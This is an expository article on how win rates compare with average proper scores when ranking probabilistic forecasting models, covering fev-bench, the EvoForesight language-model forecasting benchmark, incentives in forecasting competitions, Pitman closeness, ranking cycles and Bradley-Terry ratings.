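The pairwise win rate in fev-bench is the formula at the start of this section, with tasks as the units and each task's average error as the score. Shchur and colleagues also report an average win rate, which is the mean of a model's pairwise win rates against all the others. They compared 21 models, from simple baselines to large pretrained ones. These are some of the results under the scaled quantile loss:

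| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

*Timestral* (2026) introduces four pretrained forecasting models from the French company Mistral. The two largest rank first and second on every fev-bench metric the paper reports, ahead of the previous leader, Chronos-2. The largest has 209 million parameters.

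One limitation of win rates, according to Shchur and colleagues, is that they ignore how much two models' errors differ. For example, AutoETS, an automated version of a classical smoothing method, has a slightly higher average win rate than LightGBM, which uses decision trees. But AutoETS's typical error is 27% larger than the seasonal naive forecast's, while LightGBM's is 21% smaller.

On point forecasts, scored by the MASE, AutoETS's average win rate is almost the same, at 33.1%, but its skill score is 2.3%. Its central forecasts are therefore about as good as the baseline's, and its poor skill score for distributions probably reflects some tasks on which its quantiles were far too wide or badly misplaced. If its errors were 15% smaller than the baseline's on most tasks, about eight tasks at the benchmark's limit of 100 times the baseline's error would be enough to lower its skill score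 to −27%. Those eight tasks could lower its win rate by at most eight percentage points.

The other limitation is that a model's average win rate can change when somebody adds other models to the comparison. If two new models joined and Chronos-2 won 40% of its contests against each, its average win rate would fall from 91.4% to 86.7%, although its forecasts had not changed. The pairwise win rate of Chronos-2 against TiRex would stay the same, because it depends only on those two models' scores.

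### Win rates in EvoForesight

Questions about the news have even less in common than the series in a forecasting benchmark. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built EvoForesight, a system in which language models search for evidence and forecast events due to be settled within a day. The answer to one question might be a city's air-quality index, and the answer to another might be the winning total in a weightlifting final, in kilograms. The researchers compared 23 combinations of a language model and the software that directs its searches on the same questions.

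For each numeric question, a system gives seven quantiles, which make up a median and central intervals of 50%, 80% and 90%. The researchers compute the WIS from these and compare it only with other systems' WIS on the same question. They never average the raw WIS over questions. Their win rate for system i is

(100 / (N(M − 1))) Σ Σ w(i, j, q), summed over the N questions and the M − 1 other systems,

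where w is 1 if system i has the lower WIS on question q, ½ if it ties with system j and 0 if it loses.

Two scores count as tied if they differ by less than about one part in ten billion, which allows for computer rounding errors. This tolerance is relative, so it works the same way in every unit. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would make scale matter again, because it is negligible for hospital admissions but could hide a real difference between two forecasts of an unemployment rate.

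Counting wins also avoids a problem with scores of zero. When Chen and colleagues analyze groups of questions, they use the logarithm of each system's WIS relative to the other systems'. A perfect forecast has a WIS of zero, which has no logarithm, so they replace the zero with half the smallest positive WIS on that question. Counting wins only requires comparing the original scores, so zeros need no replacement.

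The main results also include a "relative WIS", where lower is better. It is between 0.737 and 1.106 for 22 of the 23 systems. The remaining system, which combines the research software MiroFlow with the language model GPT-5.6-Sol, has a relative WIS of 4.152. With the other three language models, MiroFlow's values are between 0.851 and 0.959.

The paper's appendix on metrics does not define relative WIS, so any explanation of the outlier is an inference. If the figure is an arithmetic mean of ratios to some reference, one terrible forecast could produce it. For example, if the system's ratio were 0.9 on 99 of 100 numeric questions, a ratio of about 326 on the last would raise the mean to 4.152. A system could easily miss by that much if it confused thousands with single units. If relative WIS is instead a geometric mean, one such miss would not be enough. The system would need, for example,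 a ratio of 1,000 on about 22% of the questions and 0.9 on the rest.

In a win rate over those 100 questions, the forecast with a ratio of 326 counts as one loss against each opponent, which lowers the win rate by one percentage point. A forecast only slightly worse than every opponent's would lower it by the same amount. Each result is 0, ½ or 1, so even a very large error can't count for more than one loss per opponent.

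The overall rating of the system with the relative WIS of 4.152 is consistent with its having made a few extreme errors. Chen and colleagues combine wins on numeric and multiple-choice questions, with equal weight, into a Bradley-Terry rating, which estimates a system's chance of beating an average opponent. The system came last with a rating of 40.7, close to the 41.6 and 42.0 of the two systems above it. If it had lost every numeric contest and won half of the multiple-choice ones, its overall win rate would have been only 25%. It therefore probably won a substantial share of its numeric contests, even though its average error was several times that of its rivals.

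## Does winning more often mean forecasting better?

A model can win most comparisons and still forecast worse. Under a proper scoring rule, a model that reports the true distribution has the best expected score. But a slightly overconfident model can beat it on most observations, because overconfidence tends to produce many small wins and a few large losses. A win rate counts all of these equally, whatever their size.

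### Exaggerated probabilities

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 every day. One forecaster reports 0.70 and a rival reports 0.71. The rival has the better Brier score on wet days, 0.0841 against 0.0900, and the worse score on dry days, 0.5041 against 0.4900. Since it rains on 70% of days, the rival wins 70% of the comparisons, but its expected score is slightly worse, at 0.2101 against 0.2100. A different rival who reports a 100% chance of rain every day would also win 70% of the comparisons, with a much worse expected score of 0.30.

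The same happens under every strictly proper score. The proof below and the later calculations for normal distributions follow directly from the definitions and do not come from a published source. Take two reports p and q, with p below q. Let D₁ be the change in score from reporting q instead of p when the event occurs, and D₀ the change when it does not. With lower scores better, strict propriety requires p to have the better expected score when the true probability is p, and q when it is q:

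p D₁ + (1 − p) D₀ > 0,

q D₁ + (1 − q) D₀ < 0.

So one change must be positive and the other negative. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (q − p)(D₀ − D₁) > 0, so D₀ is the positive one. The higher report therefore always scores better when the event occurs, however small the gap between the reports.

A win rate is not proper, because a forecaster can raise it by reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and a rival reports 0.7. A forecaster who also reports 0.7 always ties, for a win rate of 50%, while one who reports anything higher wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that nonlinear functions of a proper score are generally improper, so a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score instead of depending on a threshold. A win rate has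 such a threshold at zero, because it turns the difference between two scores into 0, ½ or 1.

### Distributions that are too narrow

Forecasters of numeric quantities can win more often by narrowing their distributions. Suppose the outcome y is standard normal. One forecaster reports that distribution, and a rival reports a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation s slightly below 1. The rival wins whenever a small increase in s would have made its score worse.

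For the CRPS, the rate at which the score changes with s, at s = 1, is

2φ(y) − 1/√π,

where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive when φ(y) is above 1/(2√π), which means that |y| is below √(log 2), or 0.83. The rival wins whenever the outcome is that close to the mean, which happens 59.5% of the time.

Suppose the outcome y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a rival to the correct forecast has the same mean but a slightly smaller standard deviation s. The log score, where lower is better, is log s + y²/(2s²) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to s at s = 1 is 1 − y², so a slightly smaller s improves the score when the outcome is within one standard deviation of the mean. The rival therefore wins about 68.3% of the time, even though the correct forecast has the better expected score.

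Suppose the rival moves each end of the correct 90% interval inward by a small distance δ. The narrower width improves its interval score by 2δ. If the outcome is outside both intervals, the penalty rises by 20δ, so the score is 18δ worse overall. The rival wins nearly every time the outcome is inside the correct interval, so its win rate is just under 90%. Nine wins of 2δ and one loss of 18δ cancel, so a tiny error barely changes the average score. A larger error worsens the average more, because more outcomes fall outside the rival's interval.

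| Score | A slightly narrow forecast wins if the outcome is within | Share of observations won | Narrowest forecast that still wins half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.83 standard deviations | 59.5% | 65% of the true spread |
| Log score | 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 49% |
| 90% interval score | 1.64 standard deviations | just under 90% | 34% |

The last column shows how much a forecaster can narrow a forecast and still win half the time against the true one. Under the CRPS, a forecast can have 65% of the true spread, although its expected score is then 3.7% worse. Under the interval score, a "90%" interval can be about a third as wide as it should be, although it then contains only 43% of outcomes and its expected score is twice as bad (8.25 against 4.13).

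When the WIS uses few quantiles, a forecast that is too narrow can beat the true one more often than it would under the CRPS. Under EvoForesight's seven-quantile WIS, a forecast that is very slightly too narrow beats the true one on 80% of questions when the outcome is normally distributed. A forecast that is 10% too narrow wins on about 75%, and its expected WIS is only 0.5% worse.

All these examples assume that both forecasts have the right center. Errors in the center do not bring extra wins. If two normal forecasts have the correct spread but one is centered half a standard deviation too high, the off-center forecast has the better CRPS on only 40% of observations. A win rate between two real models therefore reflects both differences in information, which it usually rewards correctly, and differences in confidence, which it may reward wrongly. Differences in confidence matter most when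 the models are otherwise similar.

### A simulation with a known answer

Most benchmarks average each model's scores over several observations before determining the winner. Corani and colleagues tested how much this helps. They drew 100,000 test sets of each length (4, 28 and 100 outcomes) from a standard normal distribution. On each set they compared the average score of the true distribution with that of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.85. The table shows how often the wrong forecast won. The first row, for single outcomes, is calculated from the score formulas, and the other rows come from the simulation.

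| Outcomes per test set | CRPS | Quantile score, 90% level | Quantile score, 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 87% | 98% |
| 4 | 45% | 59% | 91% |
| 28 | 31% | 38% | 58% |
| 100 | 16% | 29% | 37% |

The true distribution had the better mean score in every case. Its expected advantage is 0.6% on the CRPS, 2% on the 90% quantile and 8% on the 99% quantile. The wrong forecast won most often on the 99% quantile, where its expected disadvantage is largest.

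The 99% quantile is 2.33 in the true distribution and 1.98 in the wrong one. The wrong forecast scores better by 0.007 when an outcome is below both quantiles, but worse by 0.69, 99 times as much, when an outcome is above both. Only 2.4% of outcomes are above 1.98, so about 91% of sets of four contain none, and the wrong forecast wins all of those sets. About 51% of sets of 28 contain none. The wrong forecast also wins some sets in which a single outcome is barely above 1.98, so it wins 58% of the sets of 28 overall.

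Corani and colleagues attribute the conflict to skewness in the score differences, meaning the true forecast's score minus the wrong one's on each test set. If most differences are slightly positive and a few are very negative, their median is positive and their mean is negative. A win rate above 50% shows only the sign of the median, whereas expected scores depend on the mean. For the 90% quantile and sets of four, the differences form separate clusters, depending on how many of the four outcomes were in the upper tail. As sets get longer, the clusters merge into a bell curve, and the mean and median come to agree.

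Only longer sets, with more outcomes averaged before each contest, bring the median closer to the mean. More sets of the same length would not have helped, because the wrong forecast at the 99% level wins 91% of 100,000 sets of four and would still win about 91% of a million.

Corani and colleagues conclude that the CRPS did not cause a problem in this experiment. This is correct when a forecast 15% too narrow is scored on sets of four or more observations, but on single observations the wrong forecast wins 56% of the time. A forecast with a smaller error can also win more often than the true one on longer sets. A normal approximation corrected for skewness gives nearly the same CRPS win rates as the simulation, and it implies that a forecast up to about 5% too narrow wins more than half of sets of four. For sets of 28, the limit is about 1%. The practical harm is small, because the expected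 CRPS of a forecast 5% too narrow is less than 0.1% worse than that of the true forecast.

### Sales data and ratios

To see whether the conflict also occurs in real data, Corani and colleagues compared two models of sales for products that sell only occasionally. The Poisson distribution requires the variance of sales to equal their mean. The negative binomial distribution allows a larger variance, so it gives more probability to sudden spikes in demand. Their largest dataset was the M5 competition's 30,490 series of daily sales, with test sets of 1 to 28 days.

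The mean scaled score favored the negative binomial at every test set length, on the CRPS and at both the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles. The negative binomial also won more series than the Poisson at every length on the CRPS. At the 97.5% quantile, however, the Poisson won more series when test sets were short and fewer when they were long. At the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson won more series at every length up to 28 days.

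A correct 99.5% quantile leaves at most one day in 200 above it. If days are independent, at least 87% of the series would have no day above it in a 28-day test set, and the model with the lower forecast for that quantile would win most of those series. The mean score includes the days above the quantile from all series, which could number more than 4,000.

Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales, so Corani and colleagues assume that the negative binomial was the right choice at high quantiles. They do so because earlier research supports it and because the count of wins moved toward it as test sets grew. They found the same conflict at high quantiles in two smaller collections of monthly series, with test sets of at most 6 months in one and 12 in the other. The better model also depended on the score, since both methods chose the Poisson at the 75% and 83.5% quantiles of the M5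 data.

A poor scaling factor could have changed which model had the better mean scaled score. Corani and colleagues tried three factors, based on the past error of a naive forecast, the past mean, and the past score of a forecast built from the series' own history. All three led to the same choice of model at every test length. They recommend using the mean scaled score whenever it disagrees with a count of wins, and suggest checking the result with at least two scaling factors.

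Ratios of scores had the same problem. In the simulation where the true distribution was known, the geometric mean ratio of the wrong forecast's score to the true one's for sets of four outcomes was 0.995 on the CRPS, 0.988 on the 90% quantile and 0.934 on the 99% quantile, so the wrong forecast looked up to 6.6% better. With 28 or more outcomes per set, all the ratios were above 1 and correctly favored the true distribution. The paper's appendix states that the true distribution had the better CRPS at every length, but its ratio of 0.995 for sets of four contradicts this.

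The median score did worse than the ratio in one case: at the 99% quantile on sets of 28, it still favored the wrong forecast, at 0.045 against 0.048.

### The size of wins and losses

A win rate can also mislead when every score is a precise estimate of its expected value. Suppose a model's score is 1% lower than its rival's on 90 of 100 series and twice as high on the other ten. Its win rate is 90%. The geometric mean of its score ratios is

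(0.99⁹⁰ × 2¹⁰)^(1/100) = 1.062,

so its scores are typically about 6% worse. Losing the ten series by about 9.5% each would be enough to cancel the 90 wins.

Whether this matters depends on what the ten losses have in common. If they are ten unrelated products in a shop, the manager may care only about the total cost. If they are the ten series with sudden spikes, the model fails when a forecast is most useful, and this can't be seen from its 90% win rate. Statisticians accept the same loss of information when they compare estimators by Pitman closeness, which is how often one estimator comes closer to the truth than another.

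Shchur and colleagues report a skill score relative to the rival alongside win rates. In this example it would be −6%, showing that the losses were larger than the wins. But a skill score has its own bias on short test sets, as the simulation's ratios show, so agreement between the two measures does not prove that the better model won.

### The case for counting wins

DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, defend counting wins. They compared forecasts of sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific by recording which model came closer to the observed value each month. Their method needs no assumption about the distribution of errors and works with almost any criterion for judging a single forecast, even one that only sorts forecasts into categories. Standard tests of differences in correlation or mean squared error often assume that the two measures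 come from independent samples, which is false when both models forecast the same months and tend to make large errors in the same ones.

They also state that the method tests whether the median difference in skill is zero, so their defense is consistent with the objection by Corani and colleagues. Their own comparison used point forecasts, which have no spread to narrow. The same method can reward overconfidence when it is used to compare distributions or intervals.

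Another advantage of win rates is that an extreme score caused by an error, such as a mistake in units, counts as only one loss. However, a model also takes only one loss for giving almost no probability to a flood that then happens. Very large scores can be the main evidence that a model is overconfident, so an analyst should look at them before choosing a measure that reduces their influence.

Averaging scores over many events before each contest removes most of the reward for overconfidence. In MacKay's example, each event has a true probability of 0.5. A forecaster who always reports 0.6 has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than one who always reports 0.5. On single events, the worse forecaster wins half the time, so counting those wins can't distinguish the two. If each contest instead compares average scores over 100 events, the worse forecaster wins about 16% of contests, and with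 400 events about 2%.

Many contests in fev-bench average over far more outcomes than the short sets in the simulation. For hourly energy demand, one contest can average 3,360 hours for each series, from 20 forecast dates with a horizon of 168 hours. Errors in neighboring hours are related, so these hours amount to fewer independent observations. The benchmark also scores only quantiles from 10% to 90%, which excludes the extreme levels where the simulation went most wrong.

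However, averaging scores within a contest lets one extreme score decide the result, and if the contest covers several unscaled series, those with larger scales can dominate the average. If each contest covers one series with many observations, the win rate approaches the share of series on which a model has the better expected score. A forecaster who reports the true distributions can lose such a contest only by chance.

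### Forecasters who compete to win

The discussion so far has treated the forecasts as fixed. But if forecasters are rewarded for winning, honest reporting may no longer be their best strategy. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe.

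In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not occur, which they believe has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports anything above 0.9, they win if the event occurs, which they believe has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule for choosing a winner makes honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well as the honest one.

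Competitors have acted on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that earned prizes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the same incentive in tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus that paid only the top few places. Staněk (2024) found in *M6 Investment Challenge* that the best strategy for finishing first in that contest was not necessarily the one with the highest expected returns.

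Gambling is more attractive when the questions depend on one another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a benchmark about American politics in 2025, with forecasts made in 2023, when the presidential election looked even. A system could assume that one candidate would win and base every answer on that guess. It would have a 50% chance of an excellent result, and so a much better chance of leading the benchmark than a system that reported its real uncertainty.

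Developers can produce the same distortion unintentionally. If they train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest win rate on single observations, they will tend to choose versions whose distributions are slightly too narrow.

### Many competitors

Exaggeration can become extreme as the number of competitors grows. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the one closest to the outcome wins, with ties broken at random. If seven report 1 and three report 0, each has a 10% chance of winning. A forecaster who switched from 1 to 0 would share a 30% chance with three others and so win 7.5% of the time, while one who switched from 0 to 1 would win 8.75% of the time. A forecaster who switched to the honest 0.7 would never win, because someone else would always be closer.

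*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves this pattern for contests with any fixed number of yes-or-no events, provided there are enough forecasters and all share the same beliefs. In every equilibrium where forecasters do not randomize, each reports only zeros and ones. The share of forecasters choosing each combination of outcomes approaches that combination's true probability, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of forecasters. The probabilities can therefore be estimated from the whole group's reports, but not from the winner's report alone.

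*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar incentive for numeric forecasts. If many experts' forecasts are close to zero and the outcome is likely to be far from zero, the winner will probably be the expert whose forecast is furthest from zero on the correct side. One of n experts can therefore raise their chance of winning from 1/n to almost 50% by reporting a number just beyond all the others on one side.

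### More questions and honest reporting

A long contest can encourage honesty, as organizers often hope, but only if the prize goes to the best total score. In a discussion below the 2020 forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a commenter speaking for Metaculus wrote that more than 20 questions was probably enough to make winning through extreme positions very unlikely. If forecasters instead earn a point for each question on which they beat an honest rival, exaggerating each answer by 0.01 gives them an advantage no matter how many questions there are.

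Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, give the first general analysis of contests for the best total score over many events. They prove that, under certain conditions, two contestants will both report approximately what they believe. They start with one event and treat the scores on all the others as an uncertain lead or deficit. The chance of winning rises with the score on this event, along a curve that depends on how uncertain the lead is. If the lead is very uncertain, the curve is almost straight over the small range that one event can affect. Maximizing the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing the expected score, which under a proper score means reporting honestly.

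The conditions are that the difference between the contestants' scores varies smoothly, that no report removes too much of the uncertainty about that difference, and that each contestant believes their chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. The bound on the possible distortion for any event then shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of events, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many events.

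Monroe and colleagues call these conditions reasonable for real competitions, but the requirement that the total score difference have a standard deviation of at least 4 seems demanding. MacKay's formula for Brier scores implies that two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1 would need about 1,600 questions to reach that level. By then, a difference in skill could easily make the contest too one-sided. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so contestants may also be nearly honest in shorter contests.

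A contestant who is far ahead has a reason to be too cautious. Monroe and colleagues consider an expert who knows the true probabilities, which are all 0.1 or 0.9, and rivals who know nothing and report 0.5. With 32 or more events, the expert does better by reporting 0.3 and 0.7 than the true probabilities. This is because, under the Brier score, an expert who reports 0.9 for the likelier outcomes beats a rival who always reports 0.5 only if more than 70% of those outcomes occur. An expert who reports 0.7 needs more than 60% of them to occur.

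Hedging helps the expert only slightly when the lead is this large. With 32 events, it lowers the expert's chance of losing from about 0.08% to 0.0006%. It does much more harm to anyone who wants to use the forecasts, because it raises the expert's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. In this example, more events make the expert's victory more certain with or without hedging, but they do not remove the incentive to hedge.

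MacKay was leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games left, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He found that they nearly matched the bookmakers', which the colleague in second place had been using all along. MacKay won by 0.002 on the average Brier score over 64 matches, a margin he attributes to luck. He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance so that contestants can't react to the standings.

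Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two strong contestants, because each must beat the highest score among the others. They also suggest showing less information on leaderboards, since contestants who know they are far ahead or behind have the strongest reasons to distort their forecasts.

### Prizes that keep forecasts honest

Witkowski and colleagues propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. For one event and two forecasters with Brier scores a and b, the first forecaster wins with probability

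½ + (b − a)/2.

This chance is linear in the forecaster's own score, so the honest report maximizes it. But the lottery often picks the worse forecaster. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, an honest forecaster would win 54.5% of lotteries against a rival who always says rain is certain. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other method that keeps both forecasters honest does better for a single event.

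One method for competitions with many independent events is to hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no major competition that has used this or a related method, and think organizers dislike leaving the choice of winner to chance.

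Srinivasan and colleagues' own alternative, WOMAC, is a deterministic method that compares each expert's forecasts with a combination of the other experts' forecasts, weighted by how well they predicted the actual outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happened, an expert who said 0.06 would score badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 0.04. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted experts' performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. The researchers acknowledge that the method's complexity makes its incentives hard to analyze directly. Their proof of honest reporting requires assumptions about the experts' beliefs and covers an ideal contest that scores experts against the true probabilities, which no organizer can observe.

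## Can win rates rank more than two models?

A benchmark usually has to rank many models, while a pairwise win rate compares only two. Average scores always give a ranking, because numbers have an order. Pairwise wins sometimes do not. Suppose three models have these scores on three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

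A beats B on tasks 1 and 2, B beats C on tasks 1 and 3, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Each of these win rates is 67%, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all the comparisons.

If the tasks were voters and the models were candidates, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which Jan Hązła and colleagues describe as an early example of intransitivity, discovered in the eighteenth century. They add that Kenneth Arrow later proved how general the problem is.

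More data may not remove a cycle. Seasonal weather outlooks often give probabilities for temperatures below, near and above normal. Suppose each of these really has a probability of one third, and three forecasters report the following every season:

| | Below normal | Near normal | Above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster P | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Forecaster Q | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Forecaster R | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

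Under the log score, the forecaster who gave the actual outcome more probability wins. In the long run, P beats R, R beats Q, and Q beats P, each in two seasons out of three. All three also beat a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, because each gives more than one third to two of the three outcomes. Yet each has an expected log score of 1.20, which is worse than that forecaster's 1.10.

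### Pitman closeness

Statisticians have long known of this problem from comparing estimators, which are formulas for estimating an unknown quantity from data. In 1937 the Australian statistician E. J. G. Pitman proposed asking how often one estimator comes closer to the truth than another. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location–scale models*, give the general form. For estimators T₁ and T₂ of a quantity θ and a loss function L, the Pitman closeness of T₁ relative to T₂ is

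P( L(T₁, θ) < L(T₂, θ) ).

The pairwise win rate has the same form, with forecasts in place of estimates, the outcome in place of θ, and a scoring rule in place of the loss.

Pitman recognized that the criterion could produce cycles. Yoo (1993), in *On Pitman domination*, describes a 1991 example by Herbert David and Salem on estimating the center of a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak) from one observation. They constructed three estimators that form a cycle, although each is, more than half the time, closer to the center than the observation.

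Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993) argued in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion* that statisticians should use the criterion "very cautiously, if ever". They considered cycles its most dramatic paradox. They also objected that it can conflict with decision theory, in which the better estimator is the one with the lower expected loss, and that it depends on the joint distribution of the two estimators. The three models at the start of this section illustrate the last point. Each scores 1, 2 and 3 once, so their individual records are identical, and the win rates depend only on which scores occur on the same task.

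The journal published the article with five replies, some for the criterion and some against. According to *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D* (Yatracos, 2011), the critics also complained that the criterion may ignore everything except a set of samples with probability just over 50%. In their examples, the favored estimator was closer less than 62% of the time. In reply, the statistician C. R. Rao changed the probabilities in one example until one estimator was closer with probability 1 − 10⁻²³, while the other still had the lower expected loss. He wrote that the critics might recommend the estimator with the lower expected loss, "but a shrewd businessman may prefer" the one that was almost always closer. Rao wanted to keep Pitman closeness as one criterion among several, except perhaps when the customer has a definite loss function.

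Robert and colleagues were not persuaded, and in their rejoinder they endorsed the hope of two other commentators, George Casella and Martin Wells, that the use of Pitman closeness "will finally cease". Yatracos complains that the rejoinder left Rao's points unanswered.

Rao's exception covers some forecast comparisons but not others. A retailer whose quantile score measures the cost of shortages and leftover stock has a definite loss function, so it should choose between models by expected score. A researcher comparing forecasts of temperatures and hospital admissions has no common loss to add up, and might reasonably want to know how often each model wins.

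Yatracos defends the criterion with the example of estimating the variance of a normal distribution from n observations. The estimate is the sum of the squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by some number. Dividing by n + 1 gives a lower mean squared error than dividing by n. With five observations, dividing by n gives an 8% higher mean squared error but comes closer to the true variance 76% of the time. With 50 observations, it comes closer 59% of the time.

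Cycles cannot arise among such estimators, because they all multiply the same positive quantity t by different factors. If c is greater than d, then ct is closer to θ than dt exactly when t is below 2θ/(c + d). Suppose t is usually closer than ct, and ct is usually closer than dt, where d < c < 1. Replacing c with d raises the threshold for t from 2θ/(1 + c) to 2θ/(1 + d), so t is closer than dt at least as often as it is closer than ct.

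Liu and Zhou show that cycles can return when the loss adds up errors on several quantities. Their construction is easiest to see with two types of machine part. Suppose an engineer observes one lifetime of each type and multiplies it by a factor to estimate that type's mean lifetime. If lifetimes follow exponential distributions and the loss is the sum of the two squared relative errors, these three methods form a cycle:

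- Using a factor of 0.92 for both types beats using 1.44 for both 62% of the time.
- Using 1.44 for both types beats using 1.44 for one and 0.92 for the other 57% of the time.
- Using 1.44 for one type and 0.92 for the other beats using 0.92 for both 57% of the time.

The methods in the last two comparisons differ on only one type, and 1.44 is the best factor for a single type under Pitman closeness. The best factor is 0.92 when both types must share one. Liu and Zhou avoid the cycle by allowing only methods that share a factor. A benchmark cannot restrict its entrants like this, and its tasks often sum errors across several series.

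### Average win rate and average rank

Benchmarks usually avoid the problem of cycles by averaging. With M models in the comparison, the average win rate of model j is

W(j) = (1/(M − 1)) Σ W(j, k), summed over all k other than j.

If every model forecasts every task, this is the average rank in another form. A model ranked first on a task beats M − 1 others, a model ranked second beats M − 2, and a model with rank r beats M − r. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy, which corresponds to counting ties as half a win. Averaging over tasks gives

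W(j) = (M − average rank of j) / (M − 1).

Shchur and colleagues compared 21 models in fev-bench. Chronos-2's average win rate of 91.4% corresponds to an average rank of 2.7, and the seasonal naive forecast's 19.6% corresponds to an average rank of 17.1. In the cycle of three models, every model has an average rank of 2 and an average win rate of 50%. The three are correctly tied, but the averages do not show that each pairwise comparison has a clear winner.

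### How a new model can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and two models. A beats B on tasks 1 to 3, so A leads with a win rate of 60%. Then a developer submits model C, with these results:

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B |
| Middle | B | C |
| Worst | C | A |

B beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three. A's average win rate is therefore (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, and B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. B now ranks above A, although their forecasts have not changed.

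A still beats each of the other models on most tasks. Voting theorists call such a candidate a Condorcet winner, and the average win rate can rank it below a rival it beats. If developers submitted two more models with almost the same forecasts as C, B's average win rate would rise to 0.85 and A's would stay at 0.6. A leaderboard with many versions of one model therefore favors the rivals that do well against that model.

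A newcomer has less effect in a large field. If A leads B by a gap g among M models, one newcomer can reverse their order only if B's win rate against it exceeds A's by more than (M − 1)g. In fev-bench, TiRex leads TimesFM-2.5 by 3.7 percentage points among 21 models, so TimesFM-2.5's win rate against the newcomer would have to be more than 74 points higher than TiRex's, which is very unlikely for two strong models. AutoETS leads LightGBM by 1.2 points, so a difference of just over 24 points would be enough. The effects of several newcomers also add up. After ten new submissions, TimesFM-2.5 would overtake TiRex if its win rate against them were more than 7.4 points higher on average.

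On a leaderboard that keeps adding models, this month's average win rates therefore aren't comparable with last year's, and two models may change order only because new competitors have joined.

A table of pairwise win rates avoids the problem, because no entry changes when other models are added or removed. The average win rate lacks this property. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that Arrow studied the property under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

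The average win rate lacks this property. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that Arrow studied the property under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

A pairwise table may contain cycles, and it becomes long to read with many models, since 21 models make 210 pairs. A leaderboard that needs one number per model could average each model's win rates against a fixed panel of opponents, or report each model's skill score against a fixed baseline. Neither number changes when somebody submits a new model.

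### Bradley-Terry ratings

Some leaderboards, including EvoForesight's, fit a statistical model to the wins instead of averaging them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a rating βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings, so equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. The formula also implies that odds multiply. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 against C, or an 86% chance of winning.

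The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. At those ratings, each competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A competitor that has won every contest has no finite rating, because a higher rating would always fit better.

When every model meets every other on every task, Bradley-Terry ratings give the same order as average win rates. Suppose model i has a higher rating than model k. Then i has a better chance than k of beating each of the other models, and a better than even chance of beating k itself. Since all pairs meet equally often, i has more expected wins, and so more actual wins.

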